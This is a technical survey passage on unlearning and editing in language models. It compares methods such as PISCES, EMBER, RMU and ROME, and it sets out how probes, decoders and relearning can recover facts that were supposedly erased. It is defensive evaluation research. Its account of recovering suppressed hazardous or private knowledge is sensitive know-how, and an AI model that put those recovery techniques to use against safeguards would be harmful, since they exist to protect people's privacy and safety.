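The results support the argument about uranium. The two editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, either left much of the topic in place or did serious damage elsewhere. On Gemma, MEMIT seems to resist relearning as well as PISCES does, but it also cut the model's general knowledge almost in half, and a damaged model may simply learn less from new texts.

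The main advantage of PISCES is its resistance to relearning on LLaMA. Before relearning, it led RMU by only 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. After relearning, the model's score returned to 93% of the original with RMU and 65% with PISCES. The relearning text did not state the answers, so PISCES had hidden much of the knowledge rather than removed it.

Uranium was one of the harder topics for PISCES. The method depends on the autoencoder having learned features that clearly belong to the topic, and the autoencoder had such features for golf and baseball but not for uranium. Across the eleven topics, erasure tended to be more complete when the features matched the topic better (the correlation between match and remaining accuracy was −0.72). PISCES also leaves attention heads unchanged, although they can store part of a fact.

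### Token embeddings

These methods also leave the embedding matrix unchanged. This matrix gives each token its initial vector, before the first layer, and the vector for "Hogwarts" may already contain a good deal of information about Harry Potter. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that this leftover information makes it easier for a model to relearn a removed topic. They designed EMBER (Embedding Erasure) to supplement methods that change the feed-forward layers.

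EMBER collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the topic and 300 neutral ones. It puts their embeddings into a matrix as columns and approximates this matrix as a product ZY. The columns of Z are shared features, and the entry Yᵢₜ is the amount of feature i in token t. Each feature may keep only the largest 1% of its entries, so it describes a small group of tokens. EMBER then selects features that are on average more than twice as strong in tokens found only in the topic sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model checks that the selected features really concern the topic. The edit to each affected token's embedding eₜ is

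eₜ ← eₜ − δ Σᵢ Yᵢₜ zᵢ, where zᵢ is column i of Z and the sum covers the selected features

With δ = 1, this subtracts exactly the part that the factorisation assigns to the topic. Suslik and colleagues found that erasure kept improving quickly until δ was about 50. At such strengths, EMBER pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction, so the result is again different from never having learned the topic. The direction still matters, since on LLaMA 3.1 8B, EMBER alone lowered accuracy on the removed topics from 84.4% to 45.8%, while random noise added to the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9%.

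The edit affects at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. After the removal of Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but it asked for context when a user asked who the main character in Harry Potter was. Tokens that belong almost entirely to one topic caused more trouble, sometimes leading to incoherent answers.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 topics, combining it with three methods that change feed-forward layers. CRISP trains the model to suppress autoencoder features tied to the topic, and SNMF removes directions found by factorising feed-forward activations. The figures below are percentage accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25. They cannot be compared directly with the PISCES results, which come from open questions and are relative to the original model.

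| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma after relearning | LLaMA 3.1 8B | LLaMA after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | – | 84.4 | – |
| RMU | 43.4 | 56 | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 47 | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 55 | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 42 | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7 | about 44 | 29.1 | 35 |

RMU on LLaMA is the clearest case for editing the embeddings. After unlearning, accuracy was slightly below guessing with or without EMBER, so a test at that point would have found no difference between the two models. After relearning, their accuracies were 23 points apart. On Gemma, however, the RMU model regained more accuracy with EMBER than without it, and finished lower only because it had started lower.

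SNMF with EMBER on LLaMA gave the best result. After relearning, the model scored 10 points above guessing, compared with 59 points for the original model. Those 10 points may not come from knowledge left in the weights, because a reference model might also gain something from the same texts.

Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions. PISCES stops a model from writing the answer to an open question, but the model can often still pick the answer from a list. Its low scores on open questions therefore overstate how much it removes. Two of the three researchers also worked on PISCES, so their test is unlikely to be biased against it. EMBER has the opposite weakness, on open questions. When combined with RMU or CRISP, it slightly raised the number of correct answers to these questions on both models, though the scores stayed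 far below those of the original models.

EMBER is also easy to undo in Gemma, because the model uses the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens, and EMBER changes only the copy used for reading. Somebody with the weights could copy the unchanged output matrix over the edited one. Models with two separate matrices do not have this problem, but in any model the edits cover only the tokens in the sample sentences. Those sentences were all in English, so a question in another language might still reach the topic through unedited tokens.

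## What separates replacement from removal

An edit sets what a model answers, while removal limits what anyone could learn from the model. The requirement for an edit concerns the output for one question x:

f(x) = o*

The requirement for removal covers every reader in some class V. Each of them must do no better with the model than without it:

I_V(M → Y) = 0

Here Y is the old value, and M is whatever the readers can see, such as an answer, a vector or the weights. If M is a vector and V contains only affine predictors, this is the guarantee LEACE gives. If M is the weights and V contains every possible reader, it is Deeb and Roger's mutual-information standard. A claim to have removed a fact therefore means little unless the developer specifies what the readers can see and what they can compute from it.

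### Projection and swap in the three-key memory

The three-key memory stores Paris, (1, 0), for "Eiffel Tower" and for "the tower Gustave Eiffel built". It stores Rome, (0, 1), for "Colosseum":

W = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0]]

The two cities differ only along the direction d = (1, −1)/√2. To project this direction out, multiply W by

P = I − ddᵀ = [[½, ½], [½, ½]]

This maps Paris and Rome to the same vector, (½, ½), so that

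PW = [[½, ½, ½], [½, ½, ½]]

No calculation on PW can recover which city any of the landmarks is in. A reader can still learn from PW that each is in Paris or Rome, because the two vectors share the component (½, ½). The projection has also removed the Colosseum's city, which may not have been intended.

Now swap the two cities instead, using S = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]:

SW = [[0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]]

Every answer is now wrong, but the memory still contains all the original information. Multiplying by S again restores W exactly, and a reader who knows about the swap can work out the right answers without restoring it.

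If we pick one of the three keys at random and call its landmark's true city Y, the uncertainty about Y is 0.918 bits, because two of the three landmarks are in Paris.

| Change to the memory | Right answers | Bits the answer carries about the true city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0.918 |
| "Eiffel Tower" edited to Rome | 2 of 3 | 0.252 |
| Paris and Rome swapped | 0 of 3 | 0.918 |
| Difference projected out | None, since the cities tie | 0 |

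A developer who measured removal by counting wrong answers could not distinguish the swap from the projection, even though the swap keeps all the information and the projection removes all of it.

### How much a wrong answer reveals

Even one wrong answer can help a reader find the right one. Suppose n answers are equally likely, and the developer replaces the true one with a value drawn at random from the other n − 1. A reader who knows this starts with log₂ n bits of uncertainty. The new value rules out one candidate and leaves n − 1 that are equally likely, so the leak is

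log₂ n − log₂(n − 1) = log₂(n/(n − 1))

With two equally likely answers, a random false answer leaks 1 bit, which is enough to identify the true one. With four, it leaks 0.415 bits. If the woman lives in a town with 500 equally likely streets, a random false street leaks only 0.003 bits.

The leak is this small only if the false value is chosen at random. A developer who thinks a believable answer should be close to the truth might choose one of the two streets next to the real one. The reader would then have only two candidates left, and the leak would be about 8 of the original 9 bits. Drawing a new false value for each version of the model also increases the leak. After a reader has seen k different wrong values, the total leak is log₂(n/(n − k)) bits, so three versions with different wrong values are enough to reveal a fact with four possible answers.

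Drawing the replacement answer at random from all n possible values, including the true one, leaks nothing about the true value, but has a one-in-n chance of leaving the true answer unchanged. A refusal also leaks nothing if the developer would have chosen the same refusal whatever the truth was. For most facts with many possible values, a randomly chosen false answer leaks a negligible amount compared with the traces that an edit leaves elsewhere in the model.

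### Overwriting every copy

Replacement can amount to removal if the developer finds every copy of a fact and picks the new value without regard to the truth. In the three-key memory, this means changing both names for the tower to Rome:

W″ = [[0, 0, 0], [1, 1, 1]]

The edited matrix contains no information about the tower's old city, because the developer would have ended up with the same matrix if the tower had always been in Rome. The edit leaves the concept of a city intact, since (1, 0) still stands for Paris and the developer could add the Louvre with that value. The projection instead destroys the difference between the cities for every landmark, including any added later if the projection stays in place.

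In theory, ROME comes close to a perfect overwrite within the one matrix it edits. Its update minimises the squared error on the stored key-value pairs, subject to the constraint that the key k* returns the new value v*. If v is the old value stored with k*, every matrix that meets the constraint has the same error on that pair, ‖v* − v‖². This constant doesn't affect which matrix minimises the total error, so the new matrix doesn't depend on v.

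This result covers only one of the places that can hold the fact. It also depends on the assumptions behind ROME's derivation and on v* being chosen independently of v. In practice, v* probably depends on the old value, because each step of the optimisation that finds v* lowers the scores of rival answers in proportion to their probabilities. The most probable rival is usually the old answer, so the vector that ROME writes may contain a component that lowers the old answer's score.

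MEMIT lacks this property even in theory. In the three-key memory, it leaves (½, ½) for the Eiffel Tower, but it would have left (0, 1) if the tower had been in Rome, so a reader who knows the method can infer the old city.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model may lose a fact but retain others from which it can be deduced. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a fictional woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a developer removes only that fact, the model may still contain the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning.

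Let F be the set of facts in the model, D the facts that the developer removes, and R a set of rules for deriving facts from one another. The developer has deeply unlearned a target fact t if

t ∉ Ω(F ∖ D, R)

where Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts by the rules. In the example, removing either the marriage or Wyatt's father along with the target is enough. The definition does not settle which one to sacrifice.

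Deep unlearning also depends on its rules. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so the two facts are strong evidence that Wyatt is Camila's child, but not proof. The mutual-information standard counts such evidence, including a home town of Lyon, which makes it likely that someone speaks French. Deep unlearning would let the model keep Lyon unless a rule connected it to French.

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for the relationships. They trained four models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Deeply removing one fact could require removing more than ten others.

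Each attempt received two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set of facts that the method removed, using whichever such set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the remaining facts that the model kept. No method reached 80% on both. The best accuracy at 80% recall was 77%, for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7b, so removing one fact also removed almost a quarter of the facts the model should have kept. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss.

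Most of the damage was to related facts. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models retained more than 80% of biographical facts but only about 60% of family relationships. Wu and colleagues found that the three best methods worked better on these models than on two smaller ones, and suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts better. They did not test RMU, ELM or PISCES. They judged whether a fact was gone by asking the model about it, so some of the facts counted as removed may only have been suppressed.

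Logical connections matter for edits too, but the developer has to follow the consequences of the new value, rather than find whatever implies the old one, as removal requires. After an edit that makes Andy Burnham prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answers to questions that depend on who holds the office, such as who chairs the cabinet.

### Features that share a direction

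Removal can also damage knowledge that has no logical connection to the target. The projection erased the city of the Colosseum because the same direction carried the tower's city. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this problem in a network small enough for them to trace what every feature contributes. Its input x has 16 features. Each is present one time in ten, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses them into a vector h of four numbers and tries to reconstruct the input:

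h = Ex, x̂ = max(Uh + b, 0)

The column e_B of E is the direction that feature B adds to h. In the main experiments, e_A = −e_B, so features A and B point in opposite directions along the same line. A linear edit that deletes B's direction therefore also deletes A's.

If the two directions are close but not on the same line, a linear map can still remove B and leave A unchanged, but it has to stretch some other vectors. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions, the largest stretch is at least a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. No such map exists when ρ is 1 or −1.

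Samanta and colleagues compared LEACE with suppression, in which they kept E fixed and trained the network to make B's output small. The table gives averages over 30 networks. The AUROC measures how well B's output distinguishes inputs that contain B from those that don't.

| Change | AUROC for B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Suppression of B's output | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

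LEACE more than doubled the error on A. Suppression did not harm A and, judged by the output, hid B as well as LEACE did. But suppression training had mainly pushed B's score below zero, where the output function cuts it off. Restoring a single number, B's old bias, raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815 across 100 networks. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

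The recovery was partial and relied on a bias saved from an earlier copy of the network. It shows that the signal survived, but not that an attacker with only the suppressed network could recover it the same way. A larger output does not prove recovery either. Taking the absolute value of B's score before the cutoff increased the output, but the output responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone. The AUROC was 0.159, so the output is informative only if reversed.

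A very small output can also carry nearly all the information. In networks with a smoother output function, suppression reduced B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851. A user would see almost no response to B, but anyone who measured the output precisely could still detect B.

Retraining the encoder E weakened B much more. When E could change as fast as the output weights during suppression, the length of e_B fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on h fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

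Samanta and colleagues traced much of this effect to the other 15 outputs. When they trained suppressed networks with a loss on only those outputs and none on B's output, the length of e_B fell to 0.0025. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, the length did not change. B is independent of the other features in this network, so what it adds to h is noise for their reconstruction, and training reduces that noise.

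Even then, some information remained. A more flexible probe, based on decision trees, scored 0.931 before the encoder adapted and 0.722 after. Its score fell to 0.502 when the researchers added a small amount of noise to h, so the remaining signal was fragile.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, where facts are rarely independent. A woman's address may help a model predict her postcode or her children's school. Training the model to keep those facts could preserve the address instead of weakening it. Samanta and colleagues leave interdependent features to future work.

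### Removal as an edit to "I don't know"

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that removal is a special case of editing. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Editing makes a model give a chosen answer y* to certain questions and leaves its other answers unchanged.
2. Unlearning makes a model stop giving the old answer y to certain questions and leaves its other answers unchanged.
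3. After successful unlearning, a model should respond to those questions as the original model responds to things it has never seen.
4. Developers usually train chat models to say that they don't know in such cases.
5. An edit whose new answer is "I don't know" therefore achieves unlearning.

In the 2026 conference version of *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the US president. An edit changes the answer from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Ordinary unlearning may produce a meaningless string, while editing the answer to a refusal produces an apology for not being able to provide the name.

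The second premise defines unlearning too loosely, because any wrong answer satisfies it. The swapped three-key memory would therefore meet the definition for all three landmarks. Li and colleagues add that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining the model without the data, but their formula omits this condition. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a model that has never seen a fact may guess. A model that had never learned when the WHO was founded might well offer a year from the 1940s.

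The argument does hold for the narrower aim of controlling the answers to a known list of questions. In that case, a refusal is a sensible new value, and editing methods are a reasonable way to install it. A fixed refusal also avoids leaking information through a wrong answer that depends on the true one.

Li and colleagues tested this on facts that models had learned in their original training. The table shows results for 40 facts in Llama-2-7b. Each score is the average share of the words in the right answer that also appear in the model's answer. Before unlearning, this score was 0.82. The combined score adds the score on retained facts to 1 minus the score on forgotten facts, so the ideal is 2. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

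| Method | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, rephrased | Retained facts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.48 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

AlphaEdit and WISE did better here than the unlearning methods. On Mistral-7B, however, gradient difference did better than both, with 1.52 on the same calculation against 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.08 for WISE. Gradient difference also scored higher than AlphaEdit, 1.54 to 1.07, on facts about fictional contracts that the researchers had added to Mistral by fine-tuning. Editing can compete with these older unlearning methods, but the results don't show that it is generally better.

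ROME broke the model when it had to change 40 facts. Li and colleagues avoided this by joining several questions into one prompt and editing the model to refuse the whole prompt. With 80 facts and five questions per prompt, ROME's combined score was 1.62, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64. The method works because many questions can share one refusal. An ordinary update could not use it, since each question needs its own new answer.

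These tests measure the model's outputs, including the probabilities and ranks of answer words. The main experiments include no probes of hidden states and no further training to see whether the facts return. Patil and colleagues could still recover old values from hidden states after ROME edits changed the answer to the fixed word "dummy", and there is little reason to expect that changing it to a refusal would remove more.

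Li and colleagues could reply that users only encounter a model's behaviour, so if a chatbot never reveals the woman's address, she may not care what its weights contain. This is a good reply when the developer keeps the weights private, but it requires the model to withhold the address under every prompt. In the experiment, rephrasing the questions recovered some of the forgotten answers for every method that had left the model usable, and the text prefix that Baser and colleagues trained recovered about half of the original outputs. The reply no longer works once the developer releases the weights, because people can then inspect the weights directly.

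### Revision and contraction

Logicians distinguished between replacing a belief and giving it up long before language models existed. Their standard theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences, together with everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change this set:

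- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer implies it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up whatever contradicts it.

Revision corresponds to editing, and contraction to removal. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes contraction as the operation for an agent that needs to "unlearn" a belief. After contracting a belief p, the agent believes neither p nor its opposite, which is close to the state that Li and colleagues want a model to express.

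The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of contraction:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that Burnham is prime minister, a person first gives up the belief that he isn't. That belief follows from two others, that Starmer is prime minister and that there is only one at a time, so the person must also give up at least one of those. The person adds the new belief only after that. In this theory, every replacement includes a removal.

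ROME has no separate step for removing the old fact, so it looks more like expansion, which adds a belief without removing any. In classical logic, adding a sentence that contradicts existing beliefs makes every conclusion follow from them. But a language model can contain both answers and still work, giving whichever is more probable in the context.

Contraction also involves the choice that Wu and colleagues faced with the Flores family. The theory considers the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, called remainders. Removing one of the smallest sufficient sets of facts in deep unlearning leaves a remainder of the model's stored facts. AGM selects the best remainders and keeps the beliefs they share. One way to choose is to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory value first, such as single observations before laws of nature. Deep unlearning is defined without such a ranking,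 so under that definition, removing the fact about Camila's marriage is as good as removing the fact about Wyatt's father.

The most disputed rule for contraction is the recovery postulate. It requires that if a person gives up p and later adds it back, all the original beliefs return:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

For this to work, the person must keep "if p, then q" for every belief q in K, including those given up along with p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where this has an absurd result. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. She then gives up the belief that he is a criminal, so she also has to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Under the postulate, she keeps "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". When she later learns that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, she has to conclude that he is a mass murderer.

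Gärdenfors defended the postulate by arguing that contraction should not lose more than necessary. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016), in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, name four authors who criticised it in 1991 alone, and several theories that do without it. One of these, severe withdrawal, keeps a belief only if it is more firmly held than the one being given up. This loses too much, because for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. A scholar might have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* when she gives up the belief that her car is outside.

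The postulate also fails if K contains only the beliefs a person has stored, without everything that follows from them. Suppose someone has stored that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter. Giving up the belief that she had a child removes both beliefs, and later learning that she did have a child does not restore them. A K of this kind is closer to a language model, which does not reliably produce everything that follows from the facts it stores.

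Recovery is useful for an update that someone may want to undo, but it would be a defect for privacy. Suppose a developer removes the fact that the woman lives north of the river, and with it the name of her street, which is on that side. A model that satisfied the postulate would keep the conditional "if she lives north of the river, she lives on that street". Anyone who found out which side she lived on could then use the model to get her street. The theory is designed to remove as little as possible, but protecting her privacy requires removing the conditional too.

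AGM also doesn't represent what someone could find by looking inside the model. K describes what a person is committed to believing, and someone who has given up a belief may still remember what it was. AGM can therefore specify what a model ought to answer after a change, but it cannot distinguish a model that suppresses an address from one that has lost it, because both could correspond to the same K.

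A language model may also not have a single set of beliefs to revise. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that a model may express the beliefs of different people depending on the context, or act more like a database that humans maintain. To compare edited models with an ideal reasoner that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, they trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted the reasoner to the same data. After an edit, the model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the reasoner's.

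Hase and colleagues also show why it can be hard to say what a model should believe after a change. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places, and there is no obvious way to assign probabilities to those places. An edit resolves this by specifying a new address, but a removal leaves it open. A reference model can supply the missing probabilities, but neither AGM belief revision nor Bayes' rule can do so without further assumptions.

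## Whether erased knowledge can be recovered by probing or further training

No one can compute how much information a real model's weights contain about a fact, so researchers test removal by trying to recover the fact. They either read the model's internal vectors with a probe or train the model further and see whether the old answers return. Both tests can miss a fact that the model still contains. They can also show a false recovery if the probe or the model learns the fact from the examples used in the test.

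### A probe for memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, built a probe that detects whether a model has memorised a text. They used harmless texts such as the MIT software licence, which even Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, recites almost word for word. For each memorised text, they wrote a paraphrase in the same style that the model cannot recite. A probe trained on a single pair would learn to recognise the words in that pair, so they trained it on all pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair. It could then succeed only by detecting something that memorised texts have in common.

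Paraphrases might also differ from originals in ways that have nothing to do with memorisation. To allow for this, Rupa and Andy repeated the test with two paraphrases of each text, neither of them memorised, and subtracted the result:

gap = accuracy (memorised text against paraphrase) − accuracy (one paraphrase against another)

The average gap across layers was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. But a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorised nothing, still had an average gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same seven texts. More than half of the average gap therefore comes from something other than memorisation. The pattern across layers is better evidence, because the random model's gap was largest in the first layer and had vanished by the last, while the trained model's gap peaked at 0.64 in the fourth of six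 layers.

To test unlearning, Rupa and Andy trained a tiny transformer with about 810,000 weights until it recited one secret sentence with certainty. They applied five methods: gradient ascent, RMU, training the model to refuse, negative preference optimisation, and a simplified version of negative preference optimisation. Four of them reduced the probability of the secret to about 0.01% or less. Gradient ascent ruined the model's other predictions without removing the secret. The probe still scored 1.000 after all five methods.

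That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The model held only one secret, so the probe had only one memorised text to recognise. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that this design guarantees a saturated score. Only setting the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero lowered the score to 0.500. This destroyed the model's recall, but it might also stop a probe that merely recognised the words from working.

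A second version of the experiment used nine secrets, so they could test the probe on secrets it had not been trained on. They used it to examine the editing method MEMIT and distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions. The teacher had been trained on the same nine openings, but with new random text after them each time, so it had no fixed continuation to memorise.

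| Model | Probability of the secret | Best probe accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 98% | 1.000 |
| After MEMIT | 0.008% | 1.000 |
| After distillation | 0.003% | 0.922 |
| Teacher | 0.0007% | 0.661 |

The student predicted ordinary text as well as the teacher did and no longer reproduced the secrets, yet the probe could still identify which openings the student had once memorised. This is the most informative result in the study because the teacher provides a baseline. The probe would reach 0.661 even on a model that had memorised nothing, so the student's 0.922 reflects something that the teacher lacks.

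The results from Pythia-70M, a pretrained model, are much less clear. The probe scored 0.929 before unlearning, 0.857 after RMU, and 0.929 after each of gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and refusal training. But there were so few texts that the best score across five layers also reached 0.929 for at least one in twenty sets of randomly shuffled labels. The scores therefore can't show whether unlearning changed the vectors.

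Even a reliable positive reading would not prove that anyone could recover the text. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the vectors in the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, which cut the gap there from 0.64 to 0.16. The model still recited, and even in the text affected most, the typical probability of each token fell by only about 11%. The probe's direction is therefore largely separate from whatever produces the words. Such a probe might reveal that a model had memorised a page about a woman without revealing her address.

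### When accuracy falls below chance

Rupa and Andy also propose a method for removing the signal. It trains the model to make memorised texts and their paraphrases look alike along the direction the probe reads, and it finds that direction again at regular intervals because training moves it.

On Pythia-70M, a new probe then got every held-out text wrong. Reversing its answers makes them all right, so an auditor who saw an accuracy of 0.000 might wrongly report that the information was gone. In the nine-secret model, accuracy at the last layer was 0.189, which becomes 0.811 when the answers are reversed. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

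This correction introduces its own bias. A useless probe will score above or below 0.5 by chance, and the correction counts both as success. In a simulation with seven texts, useless probes averaged 0.656 after correction. The right baseline is therefore the corrected scores of probes trained on shuffled labels, not 0.5.

Leaving out one pair at a time can also reverse a probe's reading when the texts have nothing in common. Suppose there are three pairs, and the memorised text differs from its paraphrase along some direction by 2, −1 and −1. If the tester leaves out the first pair, the other two average −1, so the probe predicts that the memorised text has the lower value, which is wrong for the first pair. If the tester leaves out either of the others, the remaining pairs average +½, so the probe predicts a higher value and is wrong again. Reversing the probe would therefore get all three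 pairs right, even though their average difference is zero and so doesn't help classify a fourth text.

This may explain part of the reversal, because the training objective pushes the differences between the pairs towards zero. If so, the corrected score overstates what an attacker could learn about a new text. A better test would use texts that were not used in training.

### Decoders that read out the answer

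In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to generate the forgotten answers. One question, from a test built on news articles, was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation, LLaMA-2-7B answered 2004. A decoder applied to the vector at layer 28, a few layers before the end, gave the correct answer, 2005.

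They also prove that a model's last vector can hold information that never reaches its output. The model multiplies this vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the scores for 2004 and 2005 are 2 and 1, adding 1 to every token's score makes them 3 and 2 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Moving the vector along a direction v that raises all scores equally therefore doesn't affect the output, no matter how much information about the fact is stored along v.

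Let S be the fact, R the last vector, Z the next token and C the text so far. Let μ be the average position of R along v for each value of S, and τ² the variance of the noise around it. Finally, let ε measure how far a step along v changes the scores relative to one another. Assuming that the noise is normally distributed and independent of everything else, they show that

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

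I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ is spread. When ε is zero, the output contains no information about the fact, but the vector can still contain a great deal. However, the entropy power is zero for any variable with finitely many values, so for a yes-or-no fact the first line shows only that the information is not negative. The theorem shows that a model can retain a fact without revealing it in its output, but experiments are needed to determine whether unlearned models do this.

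Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer on 80% of the questions and answers that the models were meant to forget, then tested it on the rest. They examined six unlearning methods on models with 1 to 7 billion weights. On the news articles, several methods nearly eliminated verbatim repetition in the output, but the decoders still recovered substantial parts of the wording from several layers. On WMDP's biology questions, earlier linear probes had suggested that RMU worked well, but the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from models changed with two methods that had looked weaker on multiple-choice questions.

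It is harder to say how much of this came from the unlearned models. Each decoder is as large as the model's output matrix, which has about 131 million entries in LLaMA-2-7B, so it has plenty of capacity to learn new information during its own training. TOFU's 400 questions cover only 20 invented authors, and a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. A decoder that has learned an author's genre and home country from the training questions can make good guesses on the test questions about that author. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report results for a decoder trained on a model that was never trained on these authors, which would have shown how accurate such guesses are.

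The PARS method trains models to make the best decoder fail. After brief further training on a small part of the forgotten news text, these models' score for verbatim repetition rose from 0.9 to 26.8, compared with a rise from 0.0 to 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The final score for PARS is 35% lower than for SAM on these figures, although the text of the study gives 61%. PARS also left much of the content accessible without any attack. Before relearning, it scored 40.1 on questions about the articles, compared with 63.7 for the original model.

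### How probes miss facts and how they learn them

A probe may be too simple to detect a fact that the model still holds. For example, small neural networks recovered attributes that LEACE had hidden from linear predictors. A probe may also miss a fact because it was trained to detect a different kind of trace. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it gave each token of a new secret sentence a probability of about 99%. Their probe for memorised text, which they had trained on texts from the model's original training data, scored 0.500 on this secret at almost every layer, which is chance level.

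A probe can also lead to the opposite error, appearing to recover a fact the model doesn't hold, because it learns from labelled examples. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has lost the fact that a woman lives north of the river, and trains a probe on the vectors of other residents, each labelled north or south. If the vectors contain postcodes, the probe can learn which postcodes lie north of the river. It can then place the woman correctly from her postcode, even if the model never connected her with either side.

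A probe can learn a fact from its training labels rather than detect it in the model. Using a linear probe makes this error less likely but increases the risk of missing knowledge the model still has. It is better to test the same probe on a model that never learned the fact. The probe can learn from its labels there too, so only the difference between the two scores is evidence of retention.

### Retraining on independent facts

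Further training can recover information that a probe of the vectors may miss, but it also makes it much easier to teach the model that information again. In Rupa and Andy's tiny transformer, the secret returned within three training steps after every edit they tried, but the training text contained the secret, so the model could have relearned it. When they trained an edited model for 50 steps on similar text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%.

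In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell whether retraining recovers unlearned facts or teaches them again. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest, and train the model to unlearn all of them. They then split the facts into two sets, T and V, retrain the model on T, and test it on V. If unlearning trained the model to suppress such answers in general, retraining on T may undo that suppression for V as well.

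Independence makes a positive result informative. Let Y be the answers to V, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and A the answers that the retrained model gives. The retrained model comes only from U(θ), the set T and random choices made in training, so

I(A; Y) ≤ I(U(θ), T; Y)

If T and the weights together contain no information about Y, both sides are zero, and the model can only guess. Since T alone contains no information about V, any reliable success on V must depend on information in the weights. This would not hold if T contained the year the Korean War began and V included a question about when it ended, because a model could do better than guessing using only what it learned from T.

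The facts in Deeb and Roger's random-birthdays dataset come closest to being fully independent of one another. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on made-up names paired with random birth years. They also used facts from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from different groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. Each dataset had 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They used ordinary sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, then retrained it on T and tested it on V with multiple-choice questions. Most of the experiments used LLaMA 3 8B.

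They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the retrained unlearned model / accuracy on V of the retrained original model

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, in settings that kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy on other knowledge. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, the level of guessing among four options, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

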